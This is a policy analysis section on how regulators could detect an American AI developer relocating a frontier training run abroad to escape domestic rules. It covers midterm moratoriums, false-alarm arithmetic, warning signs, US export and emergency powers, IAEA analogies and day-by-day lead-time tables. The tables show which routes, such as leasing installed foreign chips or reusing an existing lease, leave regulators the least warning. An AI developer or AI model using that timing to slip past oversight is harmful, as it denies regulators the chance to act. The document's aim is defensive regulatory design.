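American companies had a new reason to look abroad after the elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Many of the winners had promised to restrict data centres. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that about a third of 34 newly elected governors supported a ban or a temporary halt to new projects.

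Voters also backed limits on data centres in 52 of the year's 53 ballot measures on the subject, according to Ballotpedia figures in Bragg (2026), *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*.

*Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, by the data-centre tracking company Cleanview, counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. These states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41% of the national total. More than half of that is in Texas, where the defeated governor, Greg Abbott, had already suspended new grid approvals and state permits, so his successor can continue the pause by leaving the suspension in place. Georgia's governor-elect promised to sign an executive order for a pause immediately, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts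 say*.

Other estimates give different shares at risk, but the amounts of capacity can be close. A technology consultant told Sunnucks that 26% of 633 planned gigawatts were in states where the new governor wanted an immediate halt. That is about 165 gigawatts, almost the same as Cleanview's figure, so the shares differ mainly because the two sources count different numbers of planned projects. Financial Express' *US midterms shake up AI investments* quotes a higher Goldman Sachs figure of 45%, which refers to capacity that short-term moratoriums could "potentially" affect.

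Most candidates said the proposed moratoriums would last only until the state had written new rules. Cleanview considers the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction less exposed to them, and a cluster for a run like Grok 4's needs about 92 megawatts, less than 0.2% of that. Other customers have presumably claimed much of that capacity, but the moratoriums still explain a developer's plans for foreign sites in 2029 better than they explain a sudden rental of a foreign cluster for a single run.

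Some developers have more reason to build abroad than others. According to Cleanview, all of OpenAI's planned US capacity is in states whose new governor backed a pause. If OpenAI announced several foreign sites in 2027, that support for a pause would be an obvious explanation unrelated to rules on training.

The day after the vote, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that "every hyperscaler" (a company with one of the largest data-centre networks) was asking whether it needed to build outside the United States. She called building abroad a sensible way to hedge enormous investments, according to Mint's *Meta President says midterm results will make building data centers harder*, a Wall Street Journal story. Meta was looking at other countries. A week later, the head of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, described a groundswell of demand abroad, Sunnucks reports.

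Companies can expand abroad and at home at the same time. Google announced a $17 billion data centre in Wyoming the day after it announced its Malaysian plan, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. A regulator that looked only at Malaysia might have suspected that Google was shifting its computing power out of the United States.

Foreign data centres were common long before the elections. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta run them, and Oracle has built some, according to Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026). Some countries require companies to process certain data locally. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said most data centres provide everyday cloud services and that "you can't support Helsinki from New Jersey", according to NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties*. He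 was more open to discussing whether companies should keep training their most advanced models in the United States.

But construction limits could push training abroad too. The consultant Sunnucks interviewed expects training centres to be more likely to leave than centres that serve American users, which need to be close to them. A developer that trains abroad because it can't get a building permit at home may not be trying to escape any rule about training. Its relocated run would still be a concern, because the home regulator would lose sight of it. Knowing the motive would still help in guessing what the developer will do next.

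### Trump's threatened tax

On 20 November President Trump said that the United States would not let companies build data centres in other countries, then said that they could ("If they do that, they can") but would face a "tremendous tax". Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump hadn't yet told his officials and didn't specify which companies would pay, how much or when.

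Bragg points out that only Congress can impose federal taxes, and Trump didn't say whether he would ask it to. Two days later the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he had not spoken to the president about the plan. The Senate had meanwhile passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, according to AP. If the bill becomes law, it might do more to keep construction at home than the tax threat does.

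The threat somewhat supports Redwood Research's prediction of a backlash. But Trump objected to Google's Finnish project almost two years after the land sale, which suggests that a backlash may come slowly.

A tax might also make relocated runs harder to find. If it applied only to companies that build abroad, a developer could avoid it by renting chips in someone else's building. A regulator would then see fewer ordinary construction projects, and so fewer false alarms, but might miss more relocated runs because leases are much harder to notice than construction.

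### How many alarms would be false

Ordinary expansion makes preparation hard to detect because it can produce the same signs. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 developer in 200 is preparing to move a training run offshore, and that a sign such as a large foreign lease appears in 90% of those developers and 30% of the others. Only about 1.5% of the developers showing the sign would then be preparing a move.

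Among 2,000 such developers, 10 would be preparing to move a run, and 9 of those 10 would show the sign. Of the other 1,990, 597 would also show it. The probability that a developer with the sign is preparing to move a run is therefore 9 ÷ 606, or about 1.5%, which is roughly three times the 0.5% the regulator would have assumed before seeing the sign.

Further signs are easier to add using odds. The starting odds are 1 to 199, and each sign multiplies them by 90 ÷ 30 = 3, provided the signs are independent:

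odds after three signs = (1 ÷ 199) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ÷ 199

That is a probability of 27 ÷ 226, or about 12%. It would take five independent signs of this strength to make preparation more likely than not, at about 55%.

In practice, these signs tend to occur together. A developer that opens a site in Norway to serve European customers will probably rent chips there, register a local company and hire local staff. All three follow from one decision, so a regulator that has seen the chip lease should expect the other two. If every ordinary foreign site produced all three signs, seeing them together would leave the probability of preparation at 1.5%.

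Suppose, in a less extreme case, that the registration and the hiring each follow the lease in 80% of ordinary expansions and 95% of relocations. The three signs together would then raise the probability of relocation to only about 2%. A regulator that treated the signs as independent and multiplied their likelihood ratios would get a figure several times too high.

All three signs can also be missing for the same reason. A developer that already rents a foreign cluster could start a training run there without showing any of them, so their joint absence should not reassure a regulator.

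The probabilities also change with politics. If the moratoriums doubled the share of ordinary developers with a large foreign lease from 30% to 60%, a lease would raise the probability of preparation to only about 0.75%. A strict new training law at home would raise the probabilities by giving more developers a reason to leave. If 1 in 20 were preparing to move a run, one of the original signs would imply a probability of about 14%, and three independent ones about 59%. A regulator knows when its own rules take effect, so it should give the same evidence more weight in the months before and after.

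Even 1.5% may justify asking a developer a question. Writing to all 606 developers that showed the first sign would be tedious but feasible, while ordering them all to stop would disrupt 597 that had done nothing unusual.

### Combinations that would tell a regulator more

A sign can be useful even if many relocating developers don't show it, but it has to be rare in ordinary expansion. The combinations below are untested inferences from how training works and what companies have done so far.

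The most promising combination of signs is a developer canceling a training run at home and taking on foreign capacity of the same size at short notice. Ordinary expansion usually adds capacity, as with Google's sites in Wyoming and Malaysia, while relocation replaces one cluster with another. Suppose this combination appears in 30% of developers preparing a relocated run and 0.1% of the others. If 10 of 2,000 developers were preparing, it would flag 3 of them and miss the other 7, and it would also flag about 2 of the developers that were not preparing. A flagged developer would therefore have a roughly 60% chance of preparing a relocated run.

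An ordinary developer could give up capacity at home and rent it abroad because a moratorium or a late power connection stopped its domestic project. Companies also drop projects for commercial reasons. United Daily News reports that Microsoft declined to expand a data-centre deal with Nscale in Texas and was planning to scrutinise some newer cloud providers' projects more closely. If Microsoft had rented a similar amount of capacity in Norway that month, the two decisions might have been unrelated. The regulator should therefore check whether the domestic capacity was really unavailable, because giving up a cluster that already has power and working chips is much stranger than giving up a site without a permit.

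A second combination is a large foreign cluster where the developer has few customers, transfers of training data, and job advertisements for cluster operations staff. Smith's argument about Helsinki applies in reverse here. If a site must be near its users, a site with hardly any users nearby probably has another purpose. It could be for non-urgent work, such as processing large batches of documents overnight wherever electricity is cheap, but the data transfers and job advertisements would make this less likely. Even so, the combination would only show that the developer planned to train there, and the regulator would still have to find out whether the developer would otherwise have trained at home.

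The length and timing of a contract could also help. A company that serves customers from a foreign site expects to need it for years, and Anthropic's Norwegian contract runs for six. A nine-month lease at well above the market rate, starting just before a new training rule takes effect at home, would fit a single training run much better. However, a developer could sign for three years and leave early, as Anthropic's contract with SpaceX would allow, so the stated length is weak evidence unless the regulator can read the termination clause.

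A home regulator could also look for an expected training run that doesn't start at home. If a developer usually begins training a new flagship model every six months, and its domestic clusters are still busy with other work two months after the next run was due, the run may be taking place elsewhere. The evidence would be in the regulator's own country, where it is easiest to get. But developers often postpone models, so the regulator would have to ask about foreign contracts before drawing any conclusion, and by then the run could be well under way.

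A regulator could test part of this by checking how often each combination of signs appeared in hundreds of ordinary foreign leases and building projects from the past. There is no confirmed case of a US frontier developer moving a training run to escape domestic rules, and the Chinese developers went abroad for a different reason, so the regulator could not measure how often the combinations appear before such a move.

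Even the false-alarm rate would be hard to estimate. To be reasonably confident that a combination of signs appears in no more than 0.1% of ordinary cases, a regulator would have to check about 3,000 such cases without finding it, and there may not be that many large foreign leases in the world. If the true rate were 1% rather than 0.1%, the cancelled run and the matching foreign lease would imply about a 13% probability that the developer is preparing to move training offshore, instead of 60%.

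## How much warning is left after a regulator's own delays

A regulator can write to a developer to ask about a foreign lease, but it needs a legal order to stop the training run. The US government has three tools that can take effect within days: licence letters to a single company, export rules that apply on publication, and emergency orders that block transactions. None of them was designed for an American developer that rents chips in Norway and sends only data, code and money abroad.

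### Licence letters

On 26 August 2022, Nvidia received an "is informed" letter like the one to Anthropic described earlier. It covered the A100, the forthcoming H100 and any system containing them. According to Nvidia's stock-market filing, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*, the licence requirement applied "effective immediately" to all future exports to China and Russia.

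The second case took slightly longer. The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely (NVIDIA, 2025). The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. By then Nvidia had been selling the H20 for about a year. A group quoted in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story on Fidelity's site, said Tencent had already installed some in a facility used to train a large model. The licence requirement could block further shipments, but it could not stop the use of chips already delivered.

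A letter takes effect within a day, but nobody outside the government knows how long officials took to decide on either letter. The usual legal grounds are also too narrow to cover an American developer renting chips in Norway. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) reports that the 2022 letter relied on a section of the export rules about military use in six countries, including China and Russia, and that BIS rarely sends such letters. The new power in the remote access rule covers chips that might serve companies from China and other restricted places.

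BIS would probably have to argue, as it did with Anthropic, that the developer's own model or software is the export. A run that starts from scratch has no weights to export yet, and export law generally exempts published software, which includes a lot of training code.

### Rules that apply on publication

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also issue a rule without waiting for public comments. It announced the remote access rule on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. An earlier chip rule (BIS, 2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register, although companies had longer to comply with parts of it.

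Writing the rule takes much longer. The National Law Review points out that BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and had no replacement for 18 months. Even then, the new rule gave qualifying shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive, according to Morrison Foerster.

Under the rule, chips already installed abroad can need authorisation when their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS could in principle adapt this part to leased chips by writing a similar rule for foreign data centres that host large training runs for American developers. It hasn't done so, and WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given it the authority for all of the existing rule.

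The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might get quicker results by pressuring the provider, which will want more American chips. BIS has already threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion of the remote access rule, and blacklisting for the companies involved. A provider threatened with blacklisting might drop a tenant without waiting for a court to decide whether BIS was right.

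### Emergency orders

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research argues that this power would work even against a company that moved no chips, since leaving would almost certainly involve payments to foreigners. Leasing from a Norwegian provider clearly involves such payments.

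These orders have varied widely in speed. On 14 November 1979, President Carter froze Iranian government assets within hours of learning that Iran planned to withdraw its money from American banks. President Trump's order against TikTok, signed on 6 August 2020, gave the company 45 days. A judge blocked the ban on new downloads just before it was due to start, partly because IEEPA exempts "informational materials". In August 2023, President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chips, but they didn't take effect until January 2025.

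A developer fighting an IEEPA order could make at least two arguments. The first is that its weights and training data are informational materials, though the lease payments would be harder to defend that way. The second is that an American company avoiding an American training law isn't a foreign threat. Redwood Research expects courts to read the threat requirement broadly, and regards the ruling against Trump's tariffs as different because tariffs are taxes rather than outright restrictions. Both of Redwood's points are reasonable, but no court has tested either against a domestic AI developer.

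Congress could avoid most of this trouble by applying a training law to American companies wherever they train. The regulator could then order the developer's headquarters to stop, without having to regulate a foreign building.

### How the European Union differs

The EU's AI Act covers models sold in Europe even if they are trained abroad. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, require changes to it, and restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

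A European developer would therefore gain little by training in Malaysia if it wanted to sell the model at home. But the Commission mainly controls access to the market, so its power offers less protection against a model that is dangerous before release or that the developer uses internally. European export law has its own version of the licence letter for goods that aren't on the control list, but it mainly covers weapons and surveillance uses, so it has much the same gap as the American one. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are too new for anyone to know how quickly it would use them.

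### How nuclear inspectors set deadlines

Nuclear inspectors also have to detect preparations before they lead to something irreversible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts from "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the necessary plants exist, the state has tested the process, and the rest of the weapon is ready. Inspectors should be able to detect missing material in roughly the same time, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

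The table sets the IAEA's conversion times beside rough computing equivalents. The times in the last column are the estimates from earlier sections.

| Nuclear material | Conversion time | Computing equivalent | Time to first training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | Foreign cluster the developer already rents | 0–14 days |
| Pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | Installed chips a provider has free | Days to 3 months |
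| Plutonium in used fuel | 1–3 months | Chips on their way to a finished hall | 3 weeks to 7 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | Capacity under contract but not built | 12–19 months |

The pessimistic assumption is the most useful part to copy. A regulator should plan around a developer that has already cleaned its data, tested its code and found a provider, because that developer is the most likely to get away. It should also check the fastest routes most often. The IAEA's traditional goals, for example, are to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, used fuel within three months and low-enriched uranium within a year. Even a month is too slow for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, which a state could turn into bomb parts in 10 days.

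Some of the method doesn't transfer to computing. The IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium stays the same from year to year, but at the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a training run that needs 54,000 H100s would need only 6,000 two years later. A state that diverts plutonium also leaves a gap in its inventory records, whereas a developer can switch a cluster from inference to training without removing anything.

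Scher and Thiergart describe a possible substitute for counting kilograms. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, inspectors would verify samples of the work, and the operator would show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run. They also recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. That would help detect construction and chip shipments, but leased chips stay where they are, so inspectors could not detect a new tenant by tracking the chips' location.

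Inspectors have a good record when they can look beyond the sites a state declares. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest system for each type of nuclear treaty. An earlier system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Tips from intelligence agencies now help inspectors choose undeclared sites to investigate. An AI regulator that examined only the leases developers reported would risk missing unreported ones in the same way.

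Another difference is that the IAEA counts the time until a bomb component is finished, while usable warning covers only the time until the first training step. A regulator worried about the finished model therefore also has the length of the training run in which to act.

### Lead times for each route

The table below combines the lead times from earlier sections with guesses about a reasonably alert home regulator's delays. All figures are in days. (I) means inferred from a case or from published technical figures, and (G) means a guess. None of the figures is measured, because no public account gives the exact date a relocated training run began.

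| Route | Sign | Lead time | Detection delay | Response time | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | New foreign company | 3–150 (I) | 60 (G) | 30 (G) | −87 to 60 (G) |
| Any | Staff transfer | 3–120 (I) | 30 (G) | 30 (G) | −57 to 60 (G) |
| Any | Data transfer | 0–14 (I) | 7 (G) | 30 (G) | −37 to −23 (G) |
| Leasing | Contract for installed chips | 3–90 (I) | 60 (G) | 30 (G) | −87 to 0 (G) |
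| Leasing | Insider report | 14 (G) to 150 (I) | 30 (G) | 30 (G) | −46 to 90 (G) |
| Building | Contract for planned capacity | 365–580 (I) | 30 (G) | 30 (G) | 305 to 520 (G) |
| Building | Cleared land in satellite images | 365–730 (I) | 60 (G) | 30 (G) | 275 to 640 (G) |
| Building | Insider report | Over 365 (G) | 30 (G) | 30 (G) | Over 305 (G) |
| Building or shipping | Chips leave for the site | 21–210 (I) | 30 (G) | 30 (G) | −39 to 150 (G) |
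| Shipping | Licence application, where required | 49 to over 365 (I) | 0 (I) | 0 (I) | 49 to over 365 (I) |

The two zeros apply only where the exporter must wait for approval. An American developer shipping its own chips to Norway or Malaysia generally wouldn't have to wait.

The 60-day delay for company registrations and leases is optimistic, since newspapers took at least 14 weeks to report the Malaysian cases. The 30-day response time assumes that the regulator already has the power it needs. China's government took 119 days from the announcement of Manus's sale to prohibit it.

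On these assumptions, a regulator gets at least nine months of warning if the developer builds, so some warning would remain even if the guesses are far off. A company that applies for building permits may also have to register years before it could train anything. Leasing leaves much less warning, and there is only any left if the developer starts its paperwork months ahead or an employee reports the plan early.

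### A lease, day by day

Suppose an American developer wants to run a 96-day final stage of training on 2,400 H100s that a foreign provider already has. The developer needs a new local company and has to send 80 terabytes of data. The eight weeks of data work and the 80 terabytes come from the Malaysian case, and the copying time assumes a 1-gigabit connection. The other intervals are guesses.

| Day | What the developer does | What someone could notice |
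|---|---|---|
| 0 | Executives approve the run and engineers start preparing the data | Very little, since a domestic run needs the same work |
| 7 | The new company appears in the host country's register | The register entry |
| 14 | An engineer learns that the data is going abroad | The plan itself, if the engineer reports it |
| 40 | The company signs the lease and pays a deposit | The contract and the payment |
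| 57 | Copying begins | A large transfer of training data |
| 65 | Copying is complete and short tests begin | A regular rhythm in the cluster's power use |
| 69 | Training starts | The same rhythm, for much longer |

With the delays assumed above, every sign leads to an order after training has started:

| First sign the regulator acts on | Sign appears | Regulator understands | Order takes effect | Days late | Share of the run left |
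|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider report | Day 14 | Day 44 | Day 74 | 5 | 95% |
| Data transfer | Day 57 | Day 64 | Day 94 | 25 | 74% |
| Register entry | Day 7 | Day 67 | Day 97 | 28 | 71% |
| Lease | Day 40 | Day 100 | Day 130 | 61 | 36% |

The data transfer starts 50 days after the company appears in the register, yet it leads to an order three days sooner than the registration does. Training data on its way to a foreign cluster is much easier to interpret than an unfamiliar company name. But the seven-day detection delay is realistic only if the regulator can see the developer's own transfer records.

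A developer that is a returning customer needs no new company and perhaps no new lease, so the regulator might have only the 12 days between the start of copying and the first training step.

### Which assumption matters most

A day saved anywhere in the calculation adds a day of usable warning, but some figures could plausibly be further from their assumed values than others. The next table starts from the register entry in the example, which has a lead time of 62 days and a usable warning of −28 days, and changes one figure at a time.

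| Figure changed | Values tried | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 3 to 150 days | −87 to 60 |
| Detection delay | 7 to 250 days | −218 to 25 |
| Response time, with a power ready | 1 to 119 days | −117 to 1 |
| Response time, with a new rule to write | About 550 days | About −548 |

The 250 days is roughly how long the Kuala Lumpur company had been on the register before the newspaper story, if it was registered in October 2024. The 550 days is the gap between BIS dropping the AI Diffusion Rule and replacing it. That period included a lot of political disagreement, and officials would presumably move faster if they knew a frontier run was about to start. But even a tenth of that gap would be longer than the 30 days assumed here.

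Already having a legal power that covers the lease therefore makes the biggest difference. If the regulator has to write the rule after discovering the plan, no improvement in detection could make up for that delay. Once the power exists, the detection delay matters most, but its estimate has the least evidence behind it. A regulator could improve that estimate cheaply by having one team set up harmless foreign companies and leases and timing how long another team takes to notice them.

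Drafting the order in advance would also help. If that let the regulator serve it in five days instead of 30, the engineer's report in the example would lead to an order on day 49, 20 days before training. The order based on the data transfer would take effect on day 69, the day training was due to start.

### What advance notice would add

A law could require developers to tell the home regulator about large foreign leases before using them for training. If the regulator needed seven days to understand a notice and 30 to issue an order, those delays would use up all of a 37-day notice period. Sixty days' notice would leave 23 days of usable warning, and 90 days' notice would leave 53.

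In the example, a 60-day wait after signing the lease would move the start of training from day 69 to day 100. Leaving 2,400 H100s idle for those 31 days would cost about $3.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is noticeable for a small run, but the developer could use the chips for inference while it waited, delay the start of the lease, or give notice before signing.

The IAEA's experience suggests that regulators should ask for notice as early as possible. States once had to supply design information 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. Since the early 1990s the agency has asked for preliminary information as soon as a state decides to build. Iran said in 2007 that it was going back to the older rule, and two years later argued that it therefore had not had to declare its enrichment plant at Fordow sooner. A developer could similarly dispute with its regulator whether a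 lease was settled, or whether it had decided to train on the chips.

A rule requiring notice only for clusters of at least 54,000 H100s would miss the whole example, while BIS's threshold of about 750 would catch it. At the lower threshold, the regulator would receive many notices about ordinary expansion and would still have to add up leases from different providers.

A duty that applied only to new leases would miss a developer that switched an existing cluster from inference to training. The IAEA addresses a similar problem by requiring updated information whenever a plant's operation changes in a way that matters to inspectors. A training law could require notice of each large run on foreign chips, including runs under existing leases.

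A developer that gave no notice would be breaking the law before training began, so the engineer in the example could report a violation and the regulator would have grounds to step in. If that cut the response time from 30 days to 10, the order would take effect on day 54, which is 15 days before the first training step.
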